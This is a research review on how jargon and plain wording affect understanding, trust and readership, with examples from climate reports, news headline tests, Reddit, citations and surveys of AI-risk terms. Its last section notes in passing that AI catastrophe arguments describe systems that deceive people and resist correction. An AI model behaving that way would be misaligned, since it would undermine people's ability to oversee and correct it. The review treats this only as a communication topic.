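Few of these studies measured more than one or two of three outcomes: how dangerous a thing seems, how credible a warning about it seems, and what the reader would do. The students who rated the additive Hnegripitrom weren't reading a warning and hadn't been told it was harmful, so they could find it sinister without trusting anyone. Readers of a warning also have to believe its writer, and hard wording can make that less likely. *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims* reports that claims seem truer when they come from people whose names are easy to say. If a hard name makes a thing seem more sinister but its source less believable, a writer could make a danger seem greater while making the warning less credible.

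Which effect matters more probably depends on how much readers already know. The same paper notes that feelings of ease or difficulty sway people most when they have little else to go on. A name on a food label gives them almost nothing else, but a warning has content, and plain wording makes that content easier to take in. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment by Rennekamp in which investors read a company's financial report. A more readable version made their judgements of good news more positive and their judgements of bad news more negative, and they were more inclined to trust it. This is the most encouraging result here for someone who wants to convey bad news plainly, though a financial loss is a milder threat than a flood.

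There is less evidence on how jargon affects what people do. *The Dark Side of Fluency* (Dohle and Montoya, 2017) reports two experiments in which people thought drugs with easy-to-pronounce names were safer and chose higher doses of them. People made these choices only in an experiment, but the choices were consistent with how dangerous they thought the drugs were. Shulman and Bullock's messages all ended with safety advice, but the questions afterwards covered the message and the danger, so the results don't show whether jargon made anyone less likely to follow the advice.

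People can also perceive a danger without acting on it. In a preregistered experiment with 1,584 people, the researchers who developed the pandemic fatigue scale found that fatigue lowered people's intention to follow health advice. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) treats seeing a risk, seeking information about it and protecting oneself as separate steps. According to that paper, fear can make people more alert, but intense or prolonged fear can lead them to deny the danger or avoid hearing about it. Song and Schwarz suggested giving hazardous products hard-to-pronounce names so that buyers would pay closer attention to the warnings. Even if such names made the products seem more dangerous, some buyers might avoid reading the label.

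## Experiments on defining, replacing and simplifying terms

A writer who wants readers to take a warning seriously can define its jargon, replace it, rewrite the whole text in plain words or add a picture. Researchers have tested all of these, but rarely in the same experiment. Some tested what readers understood, and others only asked how easy the text felt or how much readers believed it.

### Defining words that people already use

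The best evidence on definitions concerns ordinary words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives official meanings to phrases such as "very likely". On its scale, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The reports include a table of these meanings, but a reader who meets "very likely" in a sentence has no reason to look for it, so the phrase is hidden jargon of the kind Lombrozo describes.

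In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 people at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the panel had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities it could have meant. One group got no definitions of the probability phrases. Another saw the panel's official table of definitions and could reopen it at any time. The others saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, either the official range or a narrower one.

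Both kinds of definition helped, but more than half of the people who got one still gave a best estimate for "very likely" that was too low to fit the official meaning. The share who did so was 75% without a definition, 58% with the table and 53% with numbers beside the phrase. Some of these estimates were only slightly too low, because the median with numbers beside the phrase was exactly 90%. But a quarter of participants thought that "very likely" meant less than 70%, in a sentence about whether the late 20th century was the warmest 50-year period in the northern hemisphere for 500 years.

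People also gave "very unlikely" a median of 33% when the text had no numbers and 17% when it did, though the official meaning is below 10%. The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. In one of the three that used the phrase, the very unlikely event was that heat waves and heavy rain would not keep becoming more frequent, and the double negative is easy to misread. Someone who answered 90% for that sentence and 5% for the other two would average 33%.

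### Why the everyday meaning survives

One reason is that people don't look definitions up. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Half the participants could consult the table, and the other half saw the official range beside each phrase. In all 25 samples, people read the panel's statements as closer to 50% than intended. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), people with a link to the table clicked on it only one time in eight. Their answers fitted the official meaning 27% of the time, compared with 40% for people who saw the numbers in the sentence.

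But 40% is still low for people who had the answer in front of them, so the everyday sense of a phrase must also be hard to shift. Someone who has always used "very likely" to mean about 80% won't stop because a report uses it differently. As Budescu and colleagues write, "one cannot legislate language". Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to associate fixed numbers with such phrases but still interpret them as variably as other people do when the context changes.

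The official meanings are also odd. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, including 99%, but hardly anyone would call a near certainty "likely" in conversation. In the later climate studies, how people read the phrases was also related to their ideology and beliefs about climate change, though the Illinois experiment found no consistent pattern of this kind.

### Putting the meaning beside the word

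Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, sentences from American intelligence reports that contained probability phrases. On the official scale for these reports, "likely" means 55–80%, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and the ranges don't overlap. Participants saw either no definition, a link to the full table of definitions, a pop-up that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase, or the range in brackets straight after it.

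The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1–15%, that range and the official 5–20% would share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) out of the 19 they cover together (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%.

| How readers got the definition | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
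|---|---|---|
| No definition | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Mouse-over pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made much difference. Just 47% of the people with a link opened the table, and 46% of those with pop-ups said they had used one. The researchers had already added instructions pointing out the pop-ups, because only 4 of 12 people in a trial run had noticed them. If participants in the Ohio State experiment used its pop-ups at the same rate, about half never read a definition.

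The overlap was 44% among people who used the link and 49% among those who used the pop-up, better than with no definition but well below the 66% for brackets. Link users opened the link for only about two of the eight sentences, and pop-up users reported using the pop-ups for four or five.

The results with brackets may overstate how much people learned. A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" can copy the numbers into the answer without changing their idea of what "likely" means, and may go back to the old idea on the next page. A writer can avoid this by repeating the number each time. A glossary at the start of an article, however, has much the same limitation as the panel's table.

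Choosing a definition close to what people already mean by the word also helps. In this experiment, 59% of best estimates fell inside the official range when people saw no definition. Wintle and colleagues report that the equivalent figure was 21% in an earlier study by Budescu's group, which used the climate scale. The participants and sentences were different, and Wintle's volunteers may have been unusually careful because they had signed up to hear about a research project. Still, the 38-point gap is much larger than the five points gained by giving people a link to the table.

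Budescu and his colleagues tried to fix the climate scale on this principle. They asked people what the four phrases meant in daily life and used the American answers to draw new boundaries. About 40% of the answers that British and Australian participants had already given about the panel's sentences fitted the new definitions, while 26% fitted the official ones. None of the participants had read the new definitions, so this shows only that the definitions match what people already think. The official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were also narrower than everyday usage, and answers are more likely to fall within a wider range. Budescu recommends that the panel keep the words, redefine them by ordinary usage and always print the numbers beside them.

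These experiments measured what people thought the words meant. They didn't measure whether readers trusted the authors more or found the text easier when it included the numbers.

### Explaining or replacing climate terms

Most jargon can't be replaced with a number. In a study published in 2021, Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California and her colleagues asked 20 Americans by telephone to explain eight more typical terms from the panel's reports, including "mitigation", "carbon neutral" and "tipping point". According to Ignon, in *Climate change challenge*, one participant told them, "It sounds like you're talking over people."

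*How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) summarises the interviews. Many people had never heard the terms or did not understand them, and others thought they understood but were using a meaning from another context. Seven of the 20 confused "mitigation", which here means reducing emissions, with mediation or negotiation. Eight took an "unprecedented transition" to be an unplanned or unpredictable one, and thirteen associated "sustainable development" with technological improvements. *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany* (Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause, 2024) later repeated the interviews with 24 Germans. Reinsberg and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that laypeople struggle with the reports.

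Bruine de Bruin's team suggested plainer wordings but did not test them. Reinsberg and colleagues tested wordings based on those suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 285 people, mostly university students. Half read eight sentences with the original terms, and half read the reworded versions. Everyone rated how easy each term was to understand, defined it in their own words and said how sure they were of the definition. Two raters, who didn't know which version each participant had read, marked the definitions as wrong, partly correct or correct.

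| Average result | Original terms | Plainer wording | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for definitions (0–1) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| How easy the terms were to understand (1–7) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 0.33 |
| Confidence in own definition (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.84 | 0.40 |
| Intention to act sustainably (1–7) | 5.18 | 5.33 | 0.13 (not significant) |

In this experiment, participants' tested understanding improved, if anything, more than their sense of how easy the terms were. The experiment also comes close to testing what the Ohio State one left out, because five of the eight new sentences kept the original term and explained it on the spot, as in "tipping points where it is too late to stop climate change". The other three removed or reworded the term. For example, "mitigation policies" became "policies that reduce emissions to stop climate change from getting worse".

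Neither rewording nor explaining a term worked every time. Reinsberg and colleagues tested eight terms at once, so they used a strict threshold. By that standard, understanding clearly improved for "carbon dioxide removal", which they had reworded, and "tipping point", which they had explained. Three more terms showed weaker signs of improvement, and "mitigation", "adaptation" and "abrupt change" showed none. Some readers of the original wording for carbon dioxide removal had been unsure what was being removed, and the new wording said that the carbon dioxide comes out of the air. A good explanation seems to clear up the particular mistake people make, which a writer can discover only by asking them.

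Plain explanations can also mislead. The one for "tipping points" is easy to follow but imprecise, since scientists usually mean a threshold beyond which one part of the climate, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing by itself. Humanity could pass such a threshold and still limit further warming. People who read the new wording for "adaptation" felt they understood the term better but did not define it any better, a small example of the overconfidence that simple texts can produce.

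Understanding the terms better did not make people noticeably more willing to save energy or take public transport. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its average participant was 26 and already fairly willing to do these things.

### New names for climate change

Some writers replace a term because they think it is too mild, not because it is too hard to understand. In 2019 the Guardian announced that it would use "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" in place of "climate change". Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) tested this kind of change in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?* They randomly assigned each person in a national sample of 5,137 Americans one of five terms ("climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice") and asked how familiar, concerning and urgent it was.

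"Climate change" and "global warming" were the most familiar terms and caused the most concern, "climate justice" was the least familiar and caused the least, and "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" fell in between. The researchers found no evidence that "crisis" or "emergency" made the problem seem more urgent. USC Price School's *Just say "climate change"* reports that about 88% of people knew the phrase "climate change", and only 33% recognised "climate justice". Among Democrats, 91% were concerned about climate change and 71% about climate justice, compared with 74% and 46% of independents and 37% and 23% of Republicans. Bruine de Bruin's explanation is that it is "harder to feel concern about something you're not sure you've heard of".

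The percentages for "climate justice" are weak support for that explanation, because the phrase is not another name for climate change. It refers to fairness in who causes the damage and who suffers it, which is a more political subject, and someone can worry about floods without caring about that. "Climate emergency" is a better test, because it describes the same problem in stronger words, and it did no better than the old names. The researchers also found that people who didn't know a term were generally less concerned about it and less willing to support climate policies. But they randomized which term people saw, not whether people knew it, and those who have never heard of "climate emergency" may care less about climate change to begin with.

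Song and Schwarz's invented food additives seemed more harmful with strange names, but people had nothing else to judge them by. "Climate change" brings to mind years of news about droughts and storms, and a new name brings back less of it.

The choice of term had less effect on what people said they would do. Support for climate policies and willingness to eat less red meat varied little between terms. Legal Planet's *a crisis in climate communications* (2025) cites a second article, from December 2024, whose title states that climate terminology does not influence people's willingness to act. Emma Young reports the same about "climate crisis" in *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action* (2025).

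### Rewriting the whole text

Replacing a few terms doesn't shorten long sentences or supply missing background. Rewriting the whole text addresses those problems too, but then an experiment can't show how much of any gain comes from removing jargon. Language models have made rewriting easy enough to test on many texts at once.

The largest of these experiments is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), by a team at Google. The team had a language model simplify 31 texts while keeping as much of the content as possible. The texts came from medical research, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computer science. The team randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts and then gave them multiple-choice questions.

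People who read the simplified texts got 3.9 percentage points more of the questions right and rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. The gain in understanding is real but small, at least on average across such different subjects. Google was testing its own tool, so an independent repeat would be useful, though a quiz with fixed answers is less open to biased marking than an opinion scale. The quiz did not measure whether people believed the texts or trusted whoever wrote them.

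Markowitz (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, studied both understanding and trust. He compared scientists' short summaries for general readers in the journal PNAS with summaries of the same papers by OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. In his own account, published by ASBMB as *Can AI help people trust scientists?*, he says the model's summaries were easier to read and used more common words, such as "job" instead of "occupation". In one experiment, people who read the model's summaries understood the science better and could summarise it more accurately and in more detail. SciComm Bites reports that the gain in trust mentioned earlier came with a gain in the scientists' credibility.

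The scientists' own summaries were also meant for general readers, so Markowitz was comparing plain text with even plainer text. The results suggest that scientists who try to write simply often don't go far enough, which fits the earlier evidence that specialists misjudge what outsiders know. Readers also put more trust in the summaries they understood better, so a writer need not choose between being understood and being trusted, at least in short accounts of published research. This may not hold for arguments that humanity could lose control of AI, which are much harder to believe than a short summary of a real paper.

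### Adding an infographic

A writer who has to keep technical terms can explain them with a picture. *Using infographics to reduce the negative effects of jargon* (Riggs, Shulman and Lopez, 2022) tested this on 643 Americans, with messages about how mRNA COVID-19 vaccines work. Jargon made the messages harder to process and less credible, and increased resistance to them. It also made people less inclined to get vaccinated, a more practical outcome than most jargon experiments measure.

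These harms went away when the jargon message came with an infographic. Golden reports in *Scientific jargon* that the infographic helped only when the message contained jargon, so a writer who already uses plain words would gain little from one. The infographic may have worked when the Ohio State definitions did not because readers could see it without any effort, like the bracketed numbers and unlike a pop-up.

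But the reported results don't show whether people understood the vaccines any better. Pictures could make a message feel easier to read by explaining its terms or just by making the page look friendlier. The experiment also measured people's intentions about vaccination during a pandemic, not whether they got vaccinated.

### How strong the evidence is for each remedy

The table ranks the remedies by how good the evidence is that they work, with the strongest first.

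| Remedy | Main evidence | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the meaning beside the word | Budescu; Wintle and colleagues; Reinsberg and colleagues | Knowledge; felt ease only in the smallest study | Overlap with the official meaning of 66%, against 32% with no definition |
| Rewriting the whole text | *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*; Markowitz | Knowledge, felt ease, trust | 3.9 points more correct answers; more trust in scientists |
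| Replacing single terms | Reinsberg and colleagues | Knowledge, felt ease | Clear gain in knowledge for one of three terms |
| Adding an infographic | Riggs, Shulman and Lopez | Felt ease, resistance, credibility, intentions | Removed the harm from jargon |
| Definitions that readers must open | Wintle and colleagues; the Ohio State experiment | Knowledge in one, felt ease in the other | Overlap 7 to 8 points higher; no detectable gain in felt ease |

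Putting a word's meaning beside it comes first because the result has held up in several experiments and many languages, and because researchers checked what people took the words to mean. But most of that evidence is about probability words, and a number is easier to put in brackets than an explanation of "instrumental convergence". Rewriting was tested on a larger sample than any other remedy assessed with a quiz, but its measured benefit was smaller.

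Infographics could rank higher among the remedies if someone tested their effect on knowledge. The same is true of plain wording in several of the earlier experiments, including the one at Ohio State. Feeling and knowledge usually improved together in the experiments that measured both, but the results for "adaptation" show that they don't always. Giving a danger a more alarming name doesn't belong on the list of remedies, because the climate experiments found no gain in concern or urgency.

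## Field data on what readers choose to read

Most participants in these experiments had agreed, usually for money, to read whatever the researchers gave them, but visitors to a website can leave at the first hard word. The Ohio State participants only said that jargon made them less interested in science, whereas records of clicks, comments and citations show what people did. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because in most of them nobody assigned the wording at random.

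### Headline tests at two news sites

News sites often write several headlines for one story and test them on real readers. The software shows each visitor one headline at random and records whether the visitor clicks. A headline's click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times people saw it. In the Washington Post's tests, each visitor kept seeing the same headline until the test ended. A test ended once one headline was ahead at a 95% confidence level. If that hadn't happened after 20 minutes, the test ended and the headline with the highest click-through rate won.

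*Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analysed 7,371 of the Post's headline tests from 2021 and 2022, and 22,664 from 2013 to 2015 at Upworthy, a site for uplifting stories. It scored every headline for simplicity, using an index that combined the share of common words, a readability formula, the formality of the style and the number of characters. The index measures general difficulty rather than jargon, so it would probably mark "corrigible" as hard and "hard takeoff" as easy.

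Simpler headlines got more clicks at both sites, but the differences were tiny. Within each test, the researchers compared the simplest headline with the most complex one. The correlation between the gap in simplicity and the gap in clicks was 0.055 at the Post and 0.022 at Upworthy. Squaring these figures shows that the gap in simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in click gaps at the Post and 0.05% at Upworthy.

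To show why such small effects matter, Shulman and colleagues imagine that a simpler headline raises the click-through rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, which would mean 100 extra clicks per 100,000 views and more than 200,000 extra readers a month for a site as big as the Post. That gain is hypothetical. In their Upworthy model, each extra point on the simplicity index went with about 0.2% more clicks, or about four extra clicks per 100,000 views at a click-through rate of 2%. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, but a headline would have to score more than 20 points higher to gain the imagined 100 clicks. The effect at the Post was probably a few times larger.

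Other features of a headline matter more. *Negativity drives online news consumption* reports that each negative word in an Upworthy headline raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. At the same 2% click-through rate, that is about 46 extra clicks per 100,000 views.

A separate analysis of the Upworthy tests did not find that readability helped. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, used 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same stories with the same pictures. They had preregistered the study and predicted that the more readable headlines would do worse. Their model estimates how likely a headline is to beat its rival when the two differ in only one feature:

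| Feature of the headline | Wins per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Contains "I", "my" or similar | 560 |
| Contains a negative word | 545 |
| Longer than its rival | 518 |
| Easier to read than its rival | 505 (not significant) |
| Contains "we", "our" or similar | 463 |

An easier headline would thus win about 505 times in 1,000, compared with 500 by chance, though the true number could be anywhere from 498 to 511. The two analyses don't really conflict. Shulman and colleagues also measured common words and informal style, and both sets of results fit an effect so close to zero that only a very large sample can detect it.

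Because headlines were randomly assigned, a clear difference in clicks must come from the headlines. But editors chose the words, and the simpler headline may also have been more dramatic or given away less of the story. Shulman and colleagues report that their results held up when they adjusted for content, though no adjustment can cover everything that makes a headline tempting. The data also cover only clicks, not whether anyone finished, understood or believed the story.

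These tests probably understate how much jargon deters readers. Both sites write for the general public, and Gligorić and colleagues found that Upworthy's headlines were mostly about everyday life and entertainment. Editors were therefore comparing plain headlines with slightly plainer ones. A headline full of unfamiliar terms could lose far more clicks, but these data contain few such headlines, if any.

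### Readers and journalists

Shulman and colleagues ran a survey experiment to find out why simple headlines do better. They showed 524 people ten headlines and asked which one they would pick if they were reading the news. Some people saw simple versions of the test headlines and others saw complex versions, alongside other headlines for comparison. When the test headlines were simple, 69% of people picked one of them, compared with 44% when they were complex. This gap is much wider than any in the field data, perhaps because the researchers chose versions that differed more than an editor's usual alternatives.

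Participants then saw three-word phrases and had to say which had appeared in the headlines. Those who had read the simple versions did about 0.55 standard deviations better. The researchers conclude that people skim past complex headlines and give their attention to simple ones. If so, readers may skip an article because of its difficult title and never reach the jargon inside.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 249 professional writers who had signed up for a webinar on effective writing, about half of them current or former journalists. The writers picked complex headlines about as readily as simple ones and remembered both equally well. They also recognised more phrases than the general public. They may have tried harder because the test related to their work, but their careful reading is a problem if it leads them to expect the same of their audience.

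The writers also guessed the winner in each of six pairs of real Post headlines. They got 3.09 right on average, and chance would give 3. Shulman and colleagues take this as a sign that journalists don't know what their readers want, which fits the earlier evidence that specialists misjudge outsiders. But the test is very hard. The model by Gligorić and colleagues, which used eleven features of each headline, picked the winner only 54% of the time at Upworthy, a rate that would give just over 3.2 out of 6.

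### Newcomers to a science forum

Reddit, a website made up of thousands of forums, keeps a public record of who comments and who comes back. *Explain like I am a Scientist* (August, Card and colleagues, 2020) compares 2018 posts and comments in r/science, Reddit's forum for discussing new research, with those in eleven other forums, some equally large and others on related subjects. r/science had about 21 million subscribers at the time of the study, and 57% of its contributors posted or commented once and never returned.

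August and colleagues measured how far a comment departs from the forum's usual language by training simple language models on comments by regulars, defined as people who commented at least five times in a month. Such a model estimates how probable each word is given the word before it, so a model of r/science would probably rate "reviewed" as likely after "peer". The researchers averaged the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the comment's first ten words. The result, called cross entropy, is higher the less a comment sounds like the regulars.

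The first comments of people who became regulars scored 7.30 on average, compared with 7.40 for people who left after one comment. This means the model gave the words in the leavers' comments probabilities about 7% to 10% lower on average, depending on which logarithm the researchers used. Future regulars therefore sounded slightly more like the forum when they arrived. First posts, which start a discussion, showed no clear difference between the two groups.

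August and colleagues report an effect size of 0.78, which is close to large by convention but exaggerates the gap between individual people. They seem to have divided by the standard deviation of averages of 250 comments, which vary much less than single comments do. Someone reading one first comment from a future regular and one from a future leaver would have little chance of telling which was which.

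The score also measures more than jargon. r/science contained more technical terms such as "cells" and "species" than other forums did, but also more words such as "study" and "researchers" and fewer personal pronouns. One-time commenters used "I", "my" and "feel" more than regulars did, and "abstract", "journal" and "evidence" less. One of them remarked that Adderall, a drug for attention disorders, took away their hunger. The forum's rules discourage personal anecdotes, so such a person may have felt out of place because they told a story rather than because they lacked vocabulary.

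August and colleagues conclude that the forum's specialised language keeps people out. Their data fit that conclusion, but they did not assign newcomers to a more or less technical forum, and scientists may both write like the regulars and have more reason to return. They also excluded comments that moderators had deleted. Earlier research found that moderators often delete newcomers' comments, so the data probably miss some of the people with the most discouraging experiences.

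Only about 10% of newcomers to r/science came back the next month, fewer than in most of the other forums. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) reports that users of r/science give higher scores to comments with more technical terms, while users of r/askscience, where people put questions to scientists, prefer more common words. But August and colleagues found that r/askscience kept about as few newcomers, so technical language can't be the whole reason people don't return. Many may visit either forum to ask one question or make one remark and have no reason to come back.

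A group's own language can also help keep its members. *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape* (2017) compared many Reddit forums and found that newcomers' language differed most from regulars' in distinctive forums, such as a stable one about cooking. A general question-and-answer forum showed no such difference. August and colleagues note that the same research also found distinctive forums more likely to retain their users. Insiders may therefore see a lively community with a shared vocabulary and not notice the people who never joined.

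*Stranger Danger!* (2023) studied comments that members of fringe Reddit forums wrote to outsiders, and whether those outsiders later joined. For r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women for their lack of sexual relationships, comments containing the group's own terms were less effective at attracting newcomers. This measures the effect of in-group terms more directly than a readability score does. But the finding comes from one notorious forum, and members who used its terms may also have said more extreme things.

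The Reddit data don't show what silent readers think. In 2018 r/science had about as many subscribers as r/pics, a forum for photographs, but less than a sixth as many comments. August and colleagues suggest that people might read without commenting because they trust a forum that sets a high bar for contributors. But Pulse Lab's *The Effects of User Comments on Science News Engagement* reports an experiment in which difficult comments seem to have made people less interested in reading the article. The researchers suspected that people take a difficult comment as a sign of a difficult article.

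### Citations among scientists

Scientists also choose what to read, and a technical title may put off researchers in neighbouring fields. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, analysed 21,486 papers on cave research, which attracts geologists, zoologists, archaeologists and others, each with their own terms. Papers with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract were cited less.

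Martínez's study counted jargon directly, unlike the headline tests and the r/science study. Kornei (2021) reports in *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* that Martínez compiled about 1,500 terms from glossaries and reviews, such as "polje" (a large flat-floored hollow in limestone country) and "vuggy" (full of small cavities). None of the papers with more than 450 citations had any of these terms in the title, and in almost all of them jargon made up less than 1% of the words in the abstract.

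A correlation can't establish the conclusion in the paper's title, that specialised terms reduce citations. Papers with many specialised terms often have specialised subjects, so fewer scientists need to cite them. *The relationship between manuscript title structure and success* found a similar pattern in the journal *Functional Ecology*, where papers with a species or genus name in the title had 6.5 fewer citations on average. A study of one beetle species would probably interest fewer ecologists than a study of all beetles, even if its title used the word "beetle" instead of the species name. Citations are also an imperfect measure of readership, since researchers read many papers they never cite.

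Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, found a similar pattern in philosophy. He estimated that papers with simpler wording had about 0.92 more citations after ten years, or about 14% of the 6.45 average for papers of that age. This relative gain is bigger than any in the headline tests, but he was using the statistical method for the first time and asked others to check his work. Like the cave study, his can't separate the effect of plain wording from the effect of a subject with wide appeal.

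Other studies point the opposite way. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common advice on writing abstracts and found that following half of it, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with significantly fewer citations. Kornei also describes a study by David Markowitz of nearly 20,000 research proposals to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder. Proposals whose abstracts used fewer common words tended to receive more money.

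The studies' results may differ partly because of who the readers were and whether they had a choice. Expert reviewers have to read a grant proposal whether or not they like its abstract, and they probably know the terms or take them as a sign of competence. A geologist skimming titles can ignore a paper written in a zoologist's vocabulary. The results may also differ because of what the studies counted. An uncommon word need not be jargon, and a longer abstract may attract citations because it mentions more things that other researchers search for.

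## Tests of AI-risk terms and messages on the public and on researchers

The experiments described so far used texts on subjects such as surgical robots, floods and crushed candy. Fewer surveys and experiments have used the terms and arguments of people who worry about AI. Most of these compared messages with different content, so they show which dangers people respond to but not how much the wording matters. A few changed only the wording, or little else.

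### Names and their descriptions

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran three pilot surveys on terms from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and overlaps with the rationalist community. The most useful one randomly assigned about 2,100 American adults to three groups. The first group (690 people) saw only terms, such as "existential risk reduction", the second (696) saw only descriptions, and the third (710) saw each term with its description. Everyone rated what they saw on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

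Rethink Priorities' design resembles the missing experiment that would compare jargon, plain words and defined jargon. But it tested the names of fields and movements rather than arguments, and measured only how much people liked those names.

People liked most of the terms substantially less on their own than in either version with a description. The averages were lower mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, as someone who didn't know what "existential security" meant probably would. So the unfamiliar names seem to have left people indifferent rather than hostile. "Effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action", a vague phrase that Rethink Priorities included as a yardstick, did about as well with or without a description. Most people can guess roughly what these terms mean.

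Printing a description beside a term therefore seems to make up for the term's obscurity, as bracketed numbers partly did for probability words. But a description also adds content, so someone who reads that existential risk reduction deals with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids may like it because they want to prevent nuclear war, whatever they think of the phrase. People who saw descriptions also rated only five items each, while people who saw bare terms rated a longer list. Rethink Priorities notes that people who rate several items tend to compare them with one another.

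"Global catastrophic risk reduction" and "existential security" had almost the same description, since both fields try to protect civilisation from pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology. Comparing them therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the name. Among people who saw only the names, "global catastrophic risk reduction" was clearly more popular than "existential security", and came just behind the two "giving" terms. The phrase is long but uses ordinary words, so a reader can work out what it means. "Existential" is less common and may remind people of a school of philosophy. Similarly, the familiar names caused the most concern in the climate-name experiment.

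"Longtermism" is the view that influencing the distant future for the better is a key moral priority. When Rethink Priorities asked people which item they liked least, longtermism was the most common answer. It was the least liked of the bare terms, and it also did poorly as a description and as a term with a description. Here a definition didn't help, presumably because people disliked the idea, or at least Rethink Priorities' wording of it. The description mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the one for catastrophic risks listed concrete threats.

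In the third survey, about 1,200 British adults rated terms with their descriptions. Rethink Priorities weighted the sample by 2024 general election vote, so the survey must date from after July of that year. On the seven-point scale, "AI safety" averaged 6.00, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism" 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Respondents were more interested in learning about global catastrophic risks and AI safety than about anything else on the list.

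These are good scores for "AI safety", but everyone saw the term and the description together, so we can't tell whether people liked the term or the description. The scores are also weak evidence of what people believe about the danger. Hardly anyone is against safety, and a person could give "AI safety" the highest score while thinking the danger is a few faulty chatbots.

Rethink Priorities tested two descriptions of work on AI risk in the first survey, of about 1,400 American adults. Half read "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The other half read about preventing threats from advanced AI "which could threaten the extinction of humanity". Both groups then rated how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to this work. Neither description contains much jargon, but they differ in content, since the first proposes research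 and regulation and the second names human extinction.

Across the eight causes in this survey, people generally liked the more controversial description less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, and absent for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities does not put AI risk in either group, so the gap there was probably modest. The controversial description of pandemics also mentioned the destruction of humanity, but Rethink Priorities suggests that COVID-19 may have made such talk sound less alarmist. If so, mentioning extinction need not put people off once they have seen the danger for themselves.

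Rethink Priorities also invited users of Manifold, a prediction-market site, to bet on six of the results. The bettors backed the wrong answer in four. For example, they gave a 72% chance that British respondents would like "effective giving" more than "AI safety". They did no better than the journalists who tried to guess which headlines had won.

All three surveys were pilots. Rethink Priorities warns against relying heavily on them until larger studies have repeated them with more wordings. It also wants later studies to show each person only one wording, in something like a real advertisement.

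### Human-like and neutral wording

Writers often use human terms for AI systems, such as "think", "decide" and "hallucinate", and critics say this misleads readers about what the systems can do. Arguments about AI catastrophe describe systems that have goals, deceive people and resist correction, so they depend on such words. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the words change what readers believe in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment with 815 Americans that kept the content of whole articles the same.

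The researchers took published articles about two kinds of AI, the language models behind chatbots and the systems that recommend products and videos. They edited each article into two versions, one describing AI in human terms and the other in neutral terms. For example, one passage says in the human-like version that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the neutral version has "the mechanisms behind them". Each participant read seven or eight pages in one style about one kind of AI. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

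Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if the wording has an effect with how likely they are if it has none. When they combined the data for the two kinds of AI, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. With about 350 people on each side of that comparison, they could still have missed differences smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

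A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. One article said that AI's abilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". After reading, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 and 37 respectively, and a value above 10 is usually considered strong evidence. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

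The evidence on the question about society is better than the evidence on safety testing. Participants answered the same question about society before and after reading, but they got different questions about safety testing the second time, in a fixed order, so some of the drop could come from the change in questions. The measure closest to the AI catastrophe argument, whether humans could lose control of AI, has the same problem, and its results were inconclusive even though the articles were about catastrophic risks. Hou and colleagues also didn't compare these readers' changes with those of people who had read something else.

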